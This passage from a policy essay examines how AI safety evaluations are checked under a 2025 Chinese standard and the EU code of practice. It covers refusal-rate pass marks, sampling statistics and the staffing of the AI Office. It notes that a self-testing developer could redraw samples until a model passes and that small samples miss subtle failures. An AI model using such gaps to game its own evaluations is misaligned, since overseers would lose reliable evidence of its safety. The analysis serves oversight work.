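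A model that falls short of the standard can also pass by chance. One that refuses 93% of forbidden questions overall will reach the 95% pass mark on a random sample of 300 about one time in ten, and a company that tests itself could keep drawing new samples until it passed. The 2025 standard's translators at Georgetown University also consider it unclear how far anyone can enforce its stricter provisions while Chinese developers compete fiercely and release models quickly.

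The European code also relies on documents and on the developer's choices. The developer defines the levels of danger, decides what risk is acceptable and writes the report that justifies the release. Qualifications are also an indirect sign of skill. Anthropic's expert chemists disagreed sharply about how much the same model helped them, so a doctorate doesn't guarantee a reliable measurement.

But the code gives the regulator some evidence it can check. The developer's report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the model refused in 30% of the runs, five random samples have an 83% chance of including at least one refusal. If it refused in 2%, the chance is only about 10%. Five samples can therefore expose a badly run test but will probably miss a subtle failure. The AI Office can ask for many more samples, and outside evaluators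 provide another check if they get the access the code provides for.

How much this achieves depends on whether the AI Office has people who can read the samples. In a July 2025 statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting warned that the office had good technical staff but far too few. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people, with better pay and faster recruitment, and complained that nobody there had the job of following the latest developments. The Commission has since gained an advisory scientific panel of 60 experts, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Advisers can help interpret difficult results, but the office needs permanent staff who understand both the models and the weapons to check every report routinely.
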